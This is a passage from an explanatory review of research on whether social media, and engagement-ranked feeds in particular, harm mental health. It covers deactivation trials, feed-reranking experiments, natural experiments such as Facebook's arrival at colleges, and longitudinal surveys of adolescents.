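The calculation assumes that the bell curve holds far into the tail, where real questionnaire scores often depart from it, and that everyone shifts by the same amount. It also assumes that using Facebook does as much harm as quitting it did good, that the effect lasts, and that it applies to people who would never volunteer for such a study. If the shift were unequal, and the same average came from a rise of 0.6 SD in a random tenth of the population, about 5,800 more people per million would be over the line. If Facebook only made contented people slightly less cheerful, the number could be zero. The election survey included three questions about mood and no diagnoses, so the figure of 3,400 illustrates how many people a small average change could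 move over the line and is not an estimate of how many people Facebook has made ill.

### Trials with young people

The election experiments excluded anyone under 18, although most public concern is about teenagers. Rausch and Haidt cite a 2024 trial in which Davis and Goldfield limited college students to an hour of social media a day for three weeks. Their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell and they slept more than a control group. But the trial had only 220 students, and the researchers had chosen them because they were already distressed.

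There is even less evidence on school pupils. *Innovations in Practice* reports a pilot trial with 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18, run to find out whether teenagers would accept 21 days without smartphones and social media. A trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, ten times the effect that giving up Facebook had on adults.

Researchers in Bradford, England, have planned a much larger trial. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), they aim to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools between September 2026 and March 2027. For six weeks, an app will limit half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it between 9 pm and 7 am. The other half will install the same app without the limits. The main outcome is anxiety, and the trial is due to finish in May 2027.

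The Bradford researchers plan to randomise whole year groups, so most pupils with a limit should have classmates with the same limit. This lets them test something closer to a school-wide or national rule. It also makes the results somewhat less precise, because pupils in the same year tend to resemble one another, and 4,500 pupils in about 36 groups provide less information than 4,500 pupils randomised individually.

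### Leaving alone, after years of use

In nearly all the other trials, participants quit while most of their friends stayed. Felton, a researcher at Baylor University, argues that such trials therefore cannot show whether social media caused the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012, even if the effects they find are small. If Yᵢ is the distress of person i, a typical trial estimates

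Yᵢ(only i quits) − Yᵢ(nobody quits)

whereas the argument about a whole generation concerns

Yᵢ(everyone quits) − Yᵢ(nobody quits).

The two are equal only if other people's use has no effect on person i, and it probably does have one. Friends may show a teenager posts on their own phones, pass on their low moods or stop meeting in person. The teenager may also feel left out, which is the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues measured. Felton compares this to one smoker quitting in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, but stresses that the evidence against social media is far weaker than the evidence against smoking. The second quantity need not be larger, though, because widespread use may also protect people, for example by creating public pressure on companies to remove harmful posts.

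Timing is a further problem. A trial might compare 16-year-olds who joined at 14 and stopped for three weeks with others who joined at 14 and carried on. Learning what social media did to them would require comparing them with people who never joined. A habit of comparing oneself with others, formed over two years, may not fade in three weeks. Felton concludes only that small effects in these trials are weak evidence against the claim that social media caused the decline. The trials are more useful to an adult deciding whether to quit alone than to a government considering a rule for everyone.

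These experiments are also of limited use for judging a particular design. Deactivating Facebook removes the ranked feed, the notifications, the like counts and friends' photographs all at once. In the 2020 experiment, participants could still use Messenger and WhatsApp, and they spent much of the freed time on other apps. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for more than a quarter of the participants and found that leaving Facebook cut time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day but total time on apps by only 9. Leaving Instagram cut time on Instagram by 20 minutes a day and made no detectable difference to the total. The Instagram result therefore shows what happened when people swapped Instagram for TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and web browsing, and several of those services also have engagement-optimised feeds.

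## Experiments that change the feed or a single feature

Researchers can test a design more directly by keeping people on the platform and changing only the order of the posts, or one surrounding feature, for a randomly chosen group. The change may affect how long people stay, how they feel while reading, or their mental health over the following months, but an effect on one of these does not necessarily mean an effect on the others.

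### Turning engagement ranking off

Several platforms keep a group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years and compare them with everyone else. According to Cunningham and colleagues, these users spend substantially less time on the platform and are less likely to keep using it, and the gap persists. Twitter set up such a group in 2016, and its members later saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In a shorter Facebook test described in a 2018 document, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days but was still falling when the test ended.

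In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election, and followed them for three months. Time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Political polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

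Lower use does not show that people were better off. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people spend less time on a feed when it becomes less moreish, but also when it becomes less interesting. The chronological feeds were worse in some respects. Guess and colleagues found that they showed people more political content on both Facebook and Instagram, and that the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, though people saw less uncivil content on Facebook. Twitter's chronological group saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher than other users. One likely reason is that companies' ranked feeds combine predictions of engagement with measures of quality, so turning ranking off can also remove some protection against bad posts. These experiments therefore compare two whole feeds and do not isolate the effect of predicting engagement.

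Turning ranking off may also fail to undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more, became more conservative in their political opinions, and became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching people the other way had little effect on their views or on which accounts they followed, according to a summary by Nature Asia. A chronological feed still shows posts from accounts that people began to follow because of the algorithm. Effects on mental health could persist in a similar way. If ranking has led a teenager to follow dozens of diet accounts, a chronological feed will keep showing their posts.

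### Emotions while reading

The best-known experiment on the emotional content of a feed is remembered mainly for how it treated its subjects. According to *Social Data*, researchers changed Facebook users' feeds in early 2012 to include more or less of certain emotional content. Kramer and colleagues published the results in 2014. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* quotes their main finding that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative posts themselves, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. The effects were tiny, and detecting effects that small takes an enormous sample. The researchers measured what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt. For example, someone might post less cheerfully out of tact when friends seem unhappy.

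The experiment involved nearly 700,000 people without their knowledge or consent, as *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media* recounts. Critics objected that Facebook had manipulated people's emotions and given them no chance to refuse. Defenders considered the study morally acceptable and urged scientists to run more like it. Companies routinely test changes to their feeds without asking users, so the outcry was partly about a common practice that the study's publication had made visible. Most of the academic experiments described below asked people to install software and answer surveys, so their participants were volunteers.

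Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked people how posts made them feel. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order.

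Ranked tweets made readers angrier by 0.27 SD, more anxious by 0.12 and sadder by 0.09, but also happier by 0.12. For political tweets, anger rose by 0.37 SD. The researchers had predicted that ranking would make people happier and less angry, since companies choose algorithms that bring users back, but only the prediction about happiness held. The SDs are based on how much reactions to tweets varied in the chronological feed, so the effects aren't comparable with the 0.06 SD improvement in people's emotional state after six weeks without Facebook.

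The audit also tests the claim that engagement reveals what users want. Overall, users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they wanted the ranked ones less (by 0.18 SD). When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets by what that user said they wanted, readers' anger, sadness and anxiety fell and their happiness rose. The drawback was that the new order showed fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, while hostility towards those opponents stayed about as common.

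X has changed its algorithm since then, but the question is still open. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users and traced the mismatch between the feed and users' stated values to conflicts in what people engage with.

Even if ranked posts provoke anger, a different feed might not leave people less angry. To test whether it would without needing a platform's permission, researchers can ask volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages on their computer. When a volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the posts X sends and passes them to the researchers' server. The server scores the posts, reorders them and returns them to the screen. The control group's posts go through the same process, with the same delay, but keep their original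 order. The extension can also insert survey questions that look much like posts.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X with 1,256 American adults in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility towards opponents or democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without changes, one experiment moved flagged posts far down the feed for a week, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with its control group. A parallel experiment added such posts and raised exposure by 23%.

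Reducing exposure lowered anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 points on a 100-point scale. Increasing it raised anger by 5.1 points and sadness by 4.4. Neither change affected calm or excitement. A survey after the experiment covered emotions over the previous week and showed no significant differences. Time spent on X did not change significantly either. Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

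The effects on anger were the same size even though one change removed nearly all the hostile posts and the other added relatively few. This is probably because the extension put each question close to where it had added or removed a hostile post, so both experiments mainly measured the reaction to having just seen one. A hostile post makes people angrier for a while, but there is no sign here that a week with fewer of them changes how people remember feeling.

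### Mental health after months of a different feed

If a new feed improved mental health only by reducing use, most experiments would be too small to detect the improvement. If the 0.06 SD gain from leaving Facebook is proportional to the time saved, a chronological feed that cuts use by a fifth would produce a gain of 0.012 SD. An experiment would need more than 100,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain that small. Any larger effect would have to come from the change in what people see.

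Experience inside the companies fits this. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018, for example, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between users whose feeds were ranked with its new "meaningful social interactions" formula and a group that had gone without it for six months.

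*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative public experiment. From September 2024 to February 2025, the researchers used a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American adults. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. Participants answered the WHO-5, a standard questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives.

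The table shows the effect of each alternative compared with the usual ranking. "Reported experience" combines answers to questions about whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something harmful. A negative number means a worse experience.

| Change to the feed | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day | Reddit, minutes a day | Reported experience (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) |
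|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Raise constructive posts and lower toxic ones | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 | −0.064 | +0.013 |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
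| Add posts from reliable news outlets | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068 | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 | −0.038 | −0.003 |

None of the effects on wellbeing is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for all five together runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, which gives good reason to doubt that these changes had even a small average effect. The effects did not differ significantly between men and women. Answers to an occasional question in the feed about feeling angry, sad or disgusted also did not change significantly. This does not contradict the results of Piccardi and colleagues, because Stray and colleagues did not time their questions to follow particular posts and received relatively few answers.

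The result is less informative about feeds in general, because participants spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. The experiment lasted six months, but participants had seen the altered feeds for only three to four months by the final survey, which 3,739 of them completed. The researchers designed the alternative feeds to reduce political hostility or add news, not to improve mental health. The feeds reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 SD, but participants reported a worse experience, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

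The results for time are easier to interpret. Browser time on Facebook fell by about 7%, as one would expect after changing a feed that the company had tuned to hold attention. On X, time rose by about 11%. Stray told Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, that the team does not know why. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that the alternatives were a respite. Whatever the cause, the increase shows that a company's existing ranking does not always hold attention as well as it could.

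Browser extensions have further limits, some of which Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*. An extension receives only the posts the platform has already chosen, so it mostly reorders a selection shaped by engagement. Stray and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting posts from elsewhere, but their extension did not move photographs and videos that had no text, although images and videos are central to worries about body image. Researchers also cannot easily use extensions to change the feeds of a whole group of friends, or to find out whether people would post different things if a new ranking rewarded them for it.

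The studies by Milli, Piccardi and Stray recruited only adults. None of the experiments in this section reports effects on diagnoses, self-harm or eating disorders. The WHO-5 comes closest to a clinical measure. Doctors sometimes use it to screen for depression, but a low score is not a diagnosis. Other recent work has concentrated on politics. A trial in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, for instance, tested whether different feeds make people's beliefs more accurate.

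Platforms have had more success reducing specific harms than improving general wellbeing. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, one platform reported that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it hard to make teenagers happier overall. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent product changes had reduced how severe users said bullying was, but not how common it was. If an experiment finds that a design has no effect on general wellbeing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the design doesn't cause a specific harm.

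### Like counts, notifications and time limits

Hiding like counts also had a narrow effect. In an internal Instagram study, it reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not change general wellbeing.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) simulated a feed by showing 585 Reddit users screenshots and asking which posts they would like to read. Hiding the numbers of votes and comments made no significant difference to which posts people chose or how they judged them. But these were strangers' posts, and people may care far more about the counts on their own. Position had a strong effect. The odds that someone would choose a post were about 40% lower when it was between sixth and tenth place than when it was at the top of the feed, although few participants gave position as a reason and their opinion of the post did not change. Some of the engagement that platforms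 treat as a sign of preference is therefore a result of their own ranking.

In Facebook's year-long test, sending more notifications eventually reduced engagement, but that result does not show how people felt. The same limitation can apply to tests of batching, where a phone delivers notifications together a few times a day, or of switching off autoplay. A fall in use shows that the feature was holding people's attention, but researchers need a separate measure of mood or sleep to show that people are better off without it.

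Tools that interrupt or limit use can change behaviour. El Malki and colleagues describe two. The app one sec adds a delay and a breathing prompt before a chosen app opens, to break the habit of opening it without thinking. MyTime let people restrict apps they considered a poor use of their time. They used those apps 21% less, and their use of other apps did not change. Allcott and colleagues found a similar reduction, 16%, when they let people set their own limits, but no significant gain in wellbeing. Because one sec and MyTime act on whole apps, their effects cannot be used to tell whether ranking, endless scrolling or something else was causing the unwanted use.

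El Malki and colleagues also built a tool, Bonsai, that changes the feed itself. Fifteen users of Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds, described in ordinary language what they wanted to see, and language models found and ranked posts to match. The participants discovered new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it a strain. Effort is also a serious obstacle on larger platforms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at most a few per cent of people on most of these platforms use any control over ranking besides choosing whom to follow. One platform found that making controls easier to find could increase their use as much as tenfold.

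## Platform roll-outs and long-term surveys of adolescents

When a platform first arrives somewhere, a whole community starts using it at about the same time, whereas people who quit a platform in an experiment usually quit alone, after years of use. If the platform reaches some places earlier than others, researchers can run a natural experiment by comparing places that have it with places that do not yet have it. Because the arrival dates are not randomly assigned, researchers also have to show that the places would otherwise have changed in the same way.

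### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and expanded to other colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the opening dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that ran at American colleges from 2000 to 2008. They built an index of poor mental health from students' answers about diagnoses, treatment and symptoms such as hopelessness.

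Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of students reporting severe depression at an early college rose from 20% before Facebook arrived to 25% afterwards, or 5 percentage points. Over the same period, the share at a college still waiting for Facebook rose from 10% to 12%, or 2 points. If the share at the early college would also have risen by 2 points without Facebook, the effect of Facebook is 5 − 2 = 3 points. The subtraction removes the lasting gap between the colleges and the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as a recession.

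Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 SD, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The share of students reporting severe depression in the past year rose by about 3 percentage points. Anorexia and bulimia barely changed. The effects were larger among students whose age, sex and other fixed traits put them at higher risk of mental illness, and they grew with each semester of access.

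The survey did not record who used Facebook, but about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile. The estimate therefore includes the effect on students whose classmates joined, and comes close to the comparison Felton wanted between everyone using a platform and nobody using it. For severe depression, the effect was 0.07 SD. In the 2018 deactivation study, people who left Facebook while others stayed improved by a similar amount, 0.09 SD, on a comparable measure. This suggests that classmates' use may have added little, but the two studies differ too much in period, participants and method for this to be more than a hint.

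The economists think the main cause was students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. Effects were stronger among students who might feel left out, such as those living off campus or outside fraternities and sororities. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank. They found no significant evidence that Facebook did harm by disrupting students' lives through excessive internet use.

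The method can mislead if depression was already rising. In the invented example above, if it had been rising by a fifth everywhere, the early college would have gone from 20% to 24% without Facebook, and the true effect would be 1 point rather than the estimated 3. The method assumes "parallel trends", meaning that without Facebook, depression would have risen by the same number of points at both colleges. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts that this assumption holds. Facebook started with elite universities and reached many community colleges last, and students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. Excluding the first group lowers the estimate to 0.059 SD, and when both the first and last groups are excluded, it is no longer statistically significant.

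With a real gap of that size, proportional growth is a smaller problem than in the example, because a rise of a fifth everywhere would explain only about a fifth of the estimate. To explain all of it, something else must have affected students at places like Harvard more than students at community colleges, at about the time Facebook arrived. Eckles suggests the spread of other internet services as one possibility.

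Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived, although Eckles points out that the margins of error are wide. When they allowed each group its own linear trend, they still found an effect of 0.077 SD. They also compared students who took the survey at the same college and time but had had Facebook access for different lengths of time because they enrolled in different years. This comparison does not require colleges to follow parallel trends, and it also linked longer access to worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues told Eckles that dropping the first group might understate the effect, because its students were more vulnerable and had used Facebook for longer. Together, these checks make it more likely than not that Facebook caused some harm.

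Facebook in 2004 had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of posts, so any harm it did to students then did not come from an engagement-optimised feed. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019, but only if its use and effects stayed the same after 2005. That assumption is hard to defend because Facebook was later redesigned, which could have made the effect larger or smaller.

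### Broadband in Italy and elsewhere

In *Lost in the Net*, Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022) estimated the effect of broadband on mental disorders using Italian towns' distances from a certain type of telephone exchange. These distances partly determined when each town got broadband. Companies had built the exchanges long before the internet, so their locations should have had nothing to do with later changes in mental health. The researchers had the records of everyone born between 1974 and 1995 whom an Italian hospital diagnosed with a mental disorder from 2001 to 2013.

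Broadband had no effect on people born before 1985, but it raised the prevalence of mental disorders by 0.08 SD among those born between 1985 and 1995, according to the final version of the paper (Zejcirovic, Donati and colleagues, 2025). Self-harm and compulsory admissions also rose in the younger group, and greater awareness of mental illness is unlikely to explain those increases. But Facebook had fewer than 5 million Italian users at the start of 2009, so social media cannot account for much of the early effect. Young people with a fast connection could also gamble, play games or stay up late.

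Studies in other countries also find that girls are worse affected. *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* (Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger, 2022) found that fibre-optic internet increased mental health diagnoses among Spanish girls and reduced their sleep and their time with family and friends. *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026) found that a rise of one standard deviation in a state's broadband access was associated with a 9.3% to 16.5% increase in suicidal thoughts among adolescents, mainly girls. Yet *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing* (Johnson and Persico) found that broadband reduced suicides in American counties, mostly among people aged 25 to 64, probably by bringing jobs.

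### How much of wellbeing screen use explains

Surveys cover far more teenagers than natural experiments do, and many include direct questions about social media. But researchers have many ways to get the result they expect from survey data. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at Oxford, tried to address this problem by running thousands of defensible analyses of the same data instead of choosing one. They used three surveys covering a total of 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. The questions in the British survey alone could be combined in more than 600 million ways, so they ran a sample of about 20,000.

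Orben's *Improving Transparency* reports median correlations between technology use and wellbeing of −0.035 and −0.005 in the two American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. According to the University of Oxford's *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019), being bullied had an association with wellbeing in the data 4.3 times as strong as that of technology use, and eating potatoes had one nearly as negative as that of technology use.

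A share of variance is easy to misread, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 teenagers, 100 are heavy users of social media, and 10 of them are depressed. Of the other 900, 45 are depressed. The share of the variance in depression that heavy use explains is

(0.10 − 0.05)² × 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.055 × 0.945) ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%.

Heavy users are nevertheless twice as likely to be depressed. The share is tiny because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would account for 5 of the 55 cases, or 9%. That would matter to a health department, even though screen time could not be used to predict a teenager's mood.

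Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, has led the replies, including *Underestimating digital media harm* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2020). *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (Twenge, Blake and colleagues, 2020), a response to a companion paper by Orben and Przybylski about time diaries, gives the most detailed objections. Twenge and her colleagues object to lumping social media together with television, and girls together with boys. They also object to straight-line correlations, since light users often do better than non-users and only heavy users do clearly worse. In the British data, they report, heavy users of social media were about twice as likely to be depressed as light users.

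Orben's own results partly support the objection to lumping technologies together. In one American survey, the correlation was −0.071 for electronic devices and −0.012 for television. In the British survey, it was −0.056 for social media and −0.032 for all technology. The correlations for electronic devices and social media are larger, but still small. Twenge reports that a re-analysis using the same technique found substantial links between social media and mental health, especially for girls.

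The choice of control variables matters more. In the British survey, the median correlation was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them. The controls included how close teenagers were to their parents and how much time they spent with them. If a distant family leads to both heavy use and unhappiness, researchers should adjust for closeness. But if heavy use drives parents and children apart, adjusting for closeness removes part of the harm researchers are trying to measure. They cannot tell which is right from a survey taken at one moment. Parry and colleagues (2024) used simulations to show that leaving out such background causes can also bias the result.

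### Following the same teenagers over time

Long-term surveys question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare each person's answers over time. Suppose Ana usually spends one hour a day on social media and scores 2 on a depression scale, while Ben usually spends three hours and scores 6. A between-person comparison links Ben's two extra hours to his four extra points, but Ben may also have a more troubled home. A within-person comparison tests whether Ben's score rises above his usual 6 after a year in which he spends more than his usual three hours. If he spends four hours a day one year and scores 7 the next, his home cannot explain the rise unless it changed too. If he still scores 6, something other than time on social media probably explains the gap between him and Ana.

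In *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence*, Nagata, Otmar and colleagues (2025) compared children both with one another and with themselves over time. They used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which follows 11,876 American children from the age of 9 or 10. Over three years, the children's average time on social media rose from about 7 minutes a day to 73. Children who generally used it more were not more depressed overall. But when a child's use was one standard deviation above their own usual level, their symptoms a year later were higher by 0.07 SD in the second year of the study and 0.09 SD in the third. The effect was not significant in the first year, when the children hardly used social media. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use in any year.

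This makes it unlikely that sad children were simply turning to social media. But an earlier change could still explain both the social media use and the depression, such as a move to a school where everyone had a phone and bullying was common. In addition, the depression scores came from parents, who may look harder for signs of trouble in a child who is always on a phone.

Findings from other long-term studies differ on whether heavier social media use comes before poorer mental health or after it. Orben, Przybylski and colleagues (2022), in *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media*, used British data on 17,409 people aged 10 to 21. Higher use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 to 15 and both sexes at 19. Lower satisfaction also predicted higher use later, at all ages. Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues (2020), in *Social Media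 Use and Depressive Symptoms*, found that depressive symptoms predicted higher use later among Finnish teenagers, but not the reverse. Nagata and colleagues also describe an Australian study by Houghton and colleagues and a Dutch one by Boer and colleagues, and After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* covers a Canadian one by Heffer and colleagues.

| Study | Country and ages | Did use predict worse mental health later? | Did worse mental health predict more use later? |
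|---|---|---|---|
| Nagata and colleagues | US, 9 to 13 | Yes, in two years out of three | No |
| Orben and colleagues | UK, 10 to 21 | Yes, at certain ages | Yes |
| Puukko and colleagues | Finland, 13 to 19 | No | Yes, slightly |
| Houghton and colleagues | Australia, 10 to 17 | No | No |
| Boer and colleagues | Netherlands, about 13 | Problematic use did; frequency did not | No |
| Heffer and colleagues | Canada, school pupils | No for girls, borderline for boys | Yes for girls |

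The newest results have not settled the question. University of Manchester researchers followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 through the city's #BeeWell survey and found no evidence, for girls or boys, that heavier social media use increased symptoms of anxiety or depression over the following year. The sample was larger than the ABCD cohort and about the same age, and the pupils reported their own feelings. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* (2026) suggests why hours of use predict so little. Young adolescents who reacted more strongly when they compared themselves with people who seemed better off later developed more depressive symptoms, whatever their level of use.

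### Addictive use and how researchers measure it

The Dutch result points to a pattern in this research, in which problematic use tends to predict poor mental health better than time spent does. Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the ABCD cohort by tracking children's answers to questions about compulsive use over several years. Advisory Board (2025), a health-care research firm, summarises the results. By the fourth year, 17.9% of participants had reported suicidal thoughts and 5.1% suicidal behaviour, which included planning as well as attempts. Children with high addictive use of mobile phones had about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict either outcome.

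If compulsion matters more than hours, a limit on daily time may miss the children at most risk. But the questionnaires may account for part of the link between compulsive use and poor mental health. One item asked children whether they used an app so much that it had "a bad effect on my schoolwork". A child whose marks are falling because of depression may blame the phone and score as addicted. Some overlap of this kind is hard to avoid when the definition of problematic use includes harm to a person's life. The study by Xiao and colleagues was also observational, so a child's distress may have caused the compulsive use.

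Anderson and Wood (2025), in *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, argue that people apply the word "addiction" far too freely. In a sample of American adults who used Instagram, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think frequent users usually open the app out of habit, without thinking, rather than because they crave it. In a second study, they prompted some users to think of their use as an addiction, and those users felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more. The label may therefore make it harder for people to cut down.

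They sampled adults, so the 2% is not an estimate for teenagers. A habit can also be harmful without being a clinical addiction, so the 2% is compatible with the estimate by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that self-control problems cause 31% of use. Many people may use apps more than they would like while very few have anything resembling a disorder.

### Benefits and differences between groups

Przybylski and Weinstein surveyed 120,115 British 15-year-olds and found that moderate screen use was associated with better wellbeing. *Positive Effects of Digital Technology Use by Adolescents* gives their threshold for smartphones as just under two hours on a weekday. Twenge reports a similar pattern in *Increases in Depression, Self‐Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, with non-users slightly worse off than people who use digital media for about an hour a day. A recent study that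 followed more than 100,000 Australian adolescents for three years also linked moderate use to better wellbeing. None of this proves that an hour a day does teenagers good, because those who never go online may have few friends to talk to, or parents too poor to buy a phone.

Social media could plausibly benefit adolescents, however. *Digital Technology and Media Use by Adolescents* cites research in which teenagers said social media made them feel happy and closer to their friends, and other work that found more social support. Any such gain may be brief, since *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral* reports a positive but short-lived association.

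Teenagers see social media's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on their peers. According to Children and Screens' *Social Media Youth Mental Health Research at a Glance* (2026), 28% of American teenagers say social media has a positive effect on them, but 11% say it has a positive effect on people their age and 48% say it has a mostly negative one. They may be judging themselves too favorably, or they may have picked up the worry about their peers from the news.

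Children and Screens reports that transgender and sexual-minority teenagers are more likely to suffer cyberbullying, and that teenagers from racial minorities who face discrimination online have a higher risk of poor mental health and suicidal thoughts. These harms come from how other users treat them, so a company might reduce them through moderation or limits on contact without making its feed less absorbing.

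### Haidt and Twenge against Odgers and Przybylski

Haidt and Twenge argue that social media helps explain why anxiety, depression and self-harm rose so quickly among adolescents, especially girls, in several Western countries in the early 2010s. Teenagers had by then taken up smartphones and social media, and no other explanation fits the timing, ages and countries as well. Heavy users do worse than light users, and girls do worse than boys. Comparing users with non-users may also understate the harm, for the reason Felton gave about people who quit alone.

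In a review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers (2024) argues the opposing case, writing that hundreds of researchers have searched for the large effects Haidt suggests and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". When studies do find a link over time, she argues, it is because teenagers who already have problems use social media more, or differently. In Przybylski's work, the correlations are tiny and depend heavily on how researchers analyse the data. Simply Psychology's *Time Spent on Social Media & Adolescent Mental Health Problems* summarises a meta-analysis of 46 studies that found no clinically relevant link with time spent. Vuorre and colleagues place the alarm in a long series, noting that people blamed cheap novels for mania and reckless behaviour early in the twentieth century and worried about radio dramas a generation later.

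Past panics are a reason to ask for good evidence, but they are not evidence about Instagram. A decline in mental health that coincides with a platform's arrival is also weak evidence that the platform caused it, because many other things change in a decade. Eckles, who belongs to neither camp, criticises the many graphs that mark a technology's arrival with a vertical line and leave readers to infer that it caused what followed.

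Odgers's claim about which comes first is too strong. After Babel, which carries Haidt's side, examined three studies that Odgers had cited. The Finnish study counted sending messages and sharing updates, not total time. A meta-analysis found no significant link over time in either direction. The Canadian study supports Odgers for girls but not for boys. Nagata's results directly contradict Odgers's claim.

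After Babel also overstates its case. It concludes that three better studies found that social media use predicted later depression. But one of them, by Grund and Luciana, tested only whether earlier symptoms predicted later use, and found that they did not. This is evidence against Odgers's view, but not for Haidt's. The study also used the same ABCD cohort as Nagata's. The remaining study, by Riehm and colleagues, followed 6,595 American adolescents and found that those who used social media for more than three hours a day were 1.6 times as likely as non-users to develop problems such as anxiety and depression. In contrast, the Manchester and Australian studies had null results.

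Poor measurement makes the size of the effect harder to determine. Orben and Przybylski found that teenagers' general estimates of their screen time correlated at only 0.18 with what they wrote in time diaries. Twenge and colleagues got 0.33 for gaming when they matched similar questions. Random errors in reported hours weaken a correlation, so the true links may be stronger than the published ones. But if unhappy teenagers overestimate their use, that error makes the links look stronger than they are.

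The evidence is consistent with a modest average harm, concentrated among girls, young adolescents and people who use social media compulsively. It does not show that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression. The largest share of the rise attributed to social media in a natural experiment is 24%, but Braghieri and colleagues calculated that figure for college students, using assumptions they call strong.

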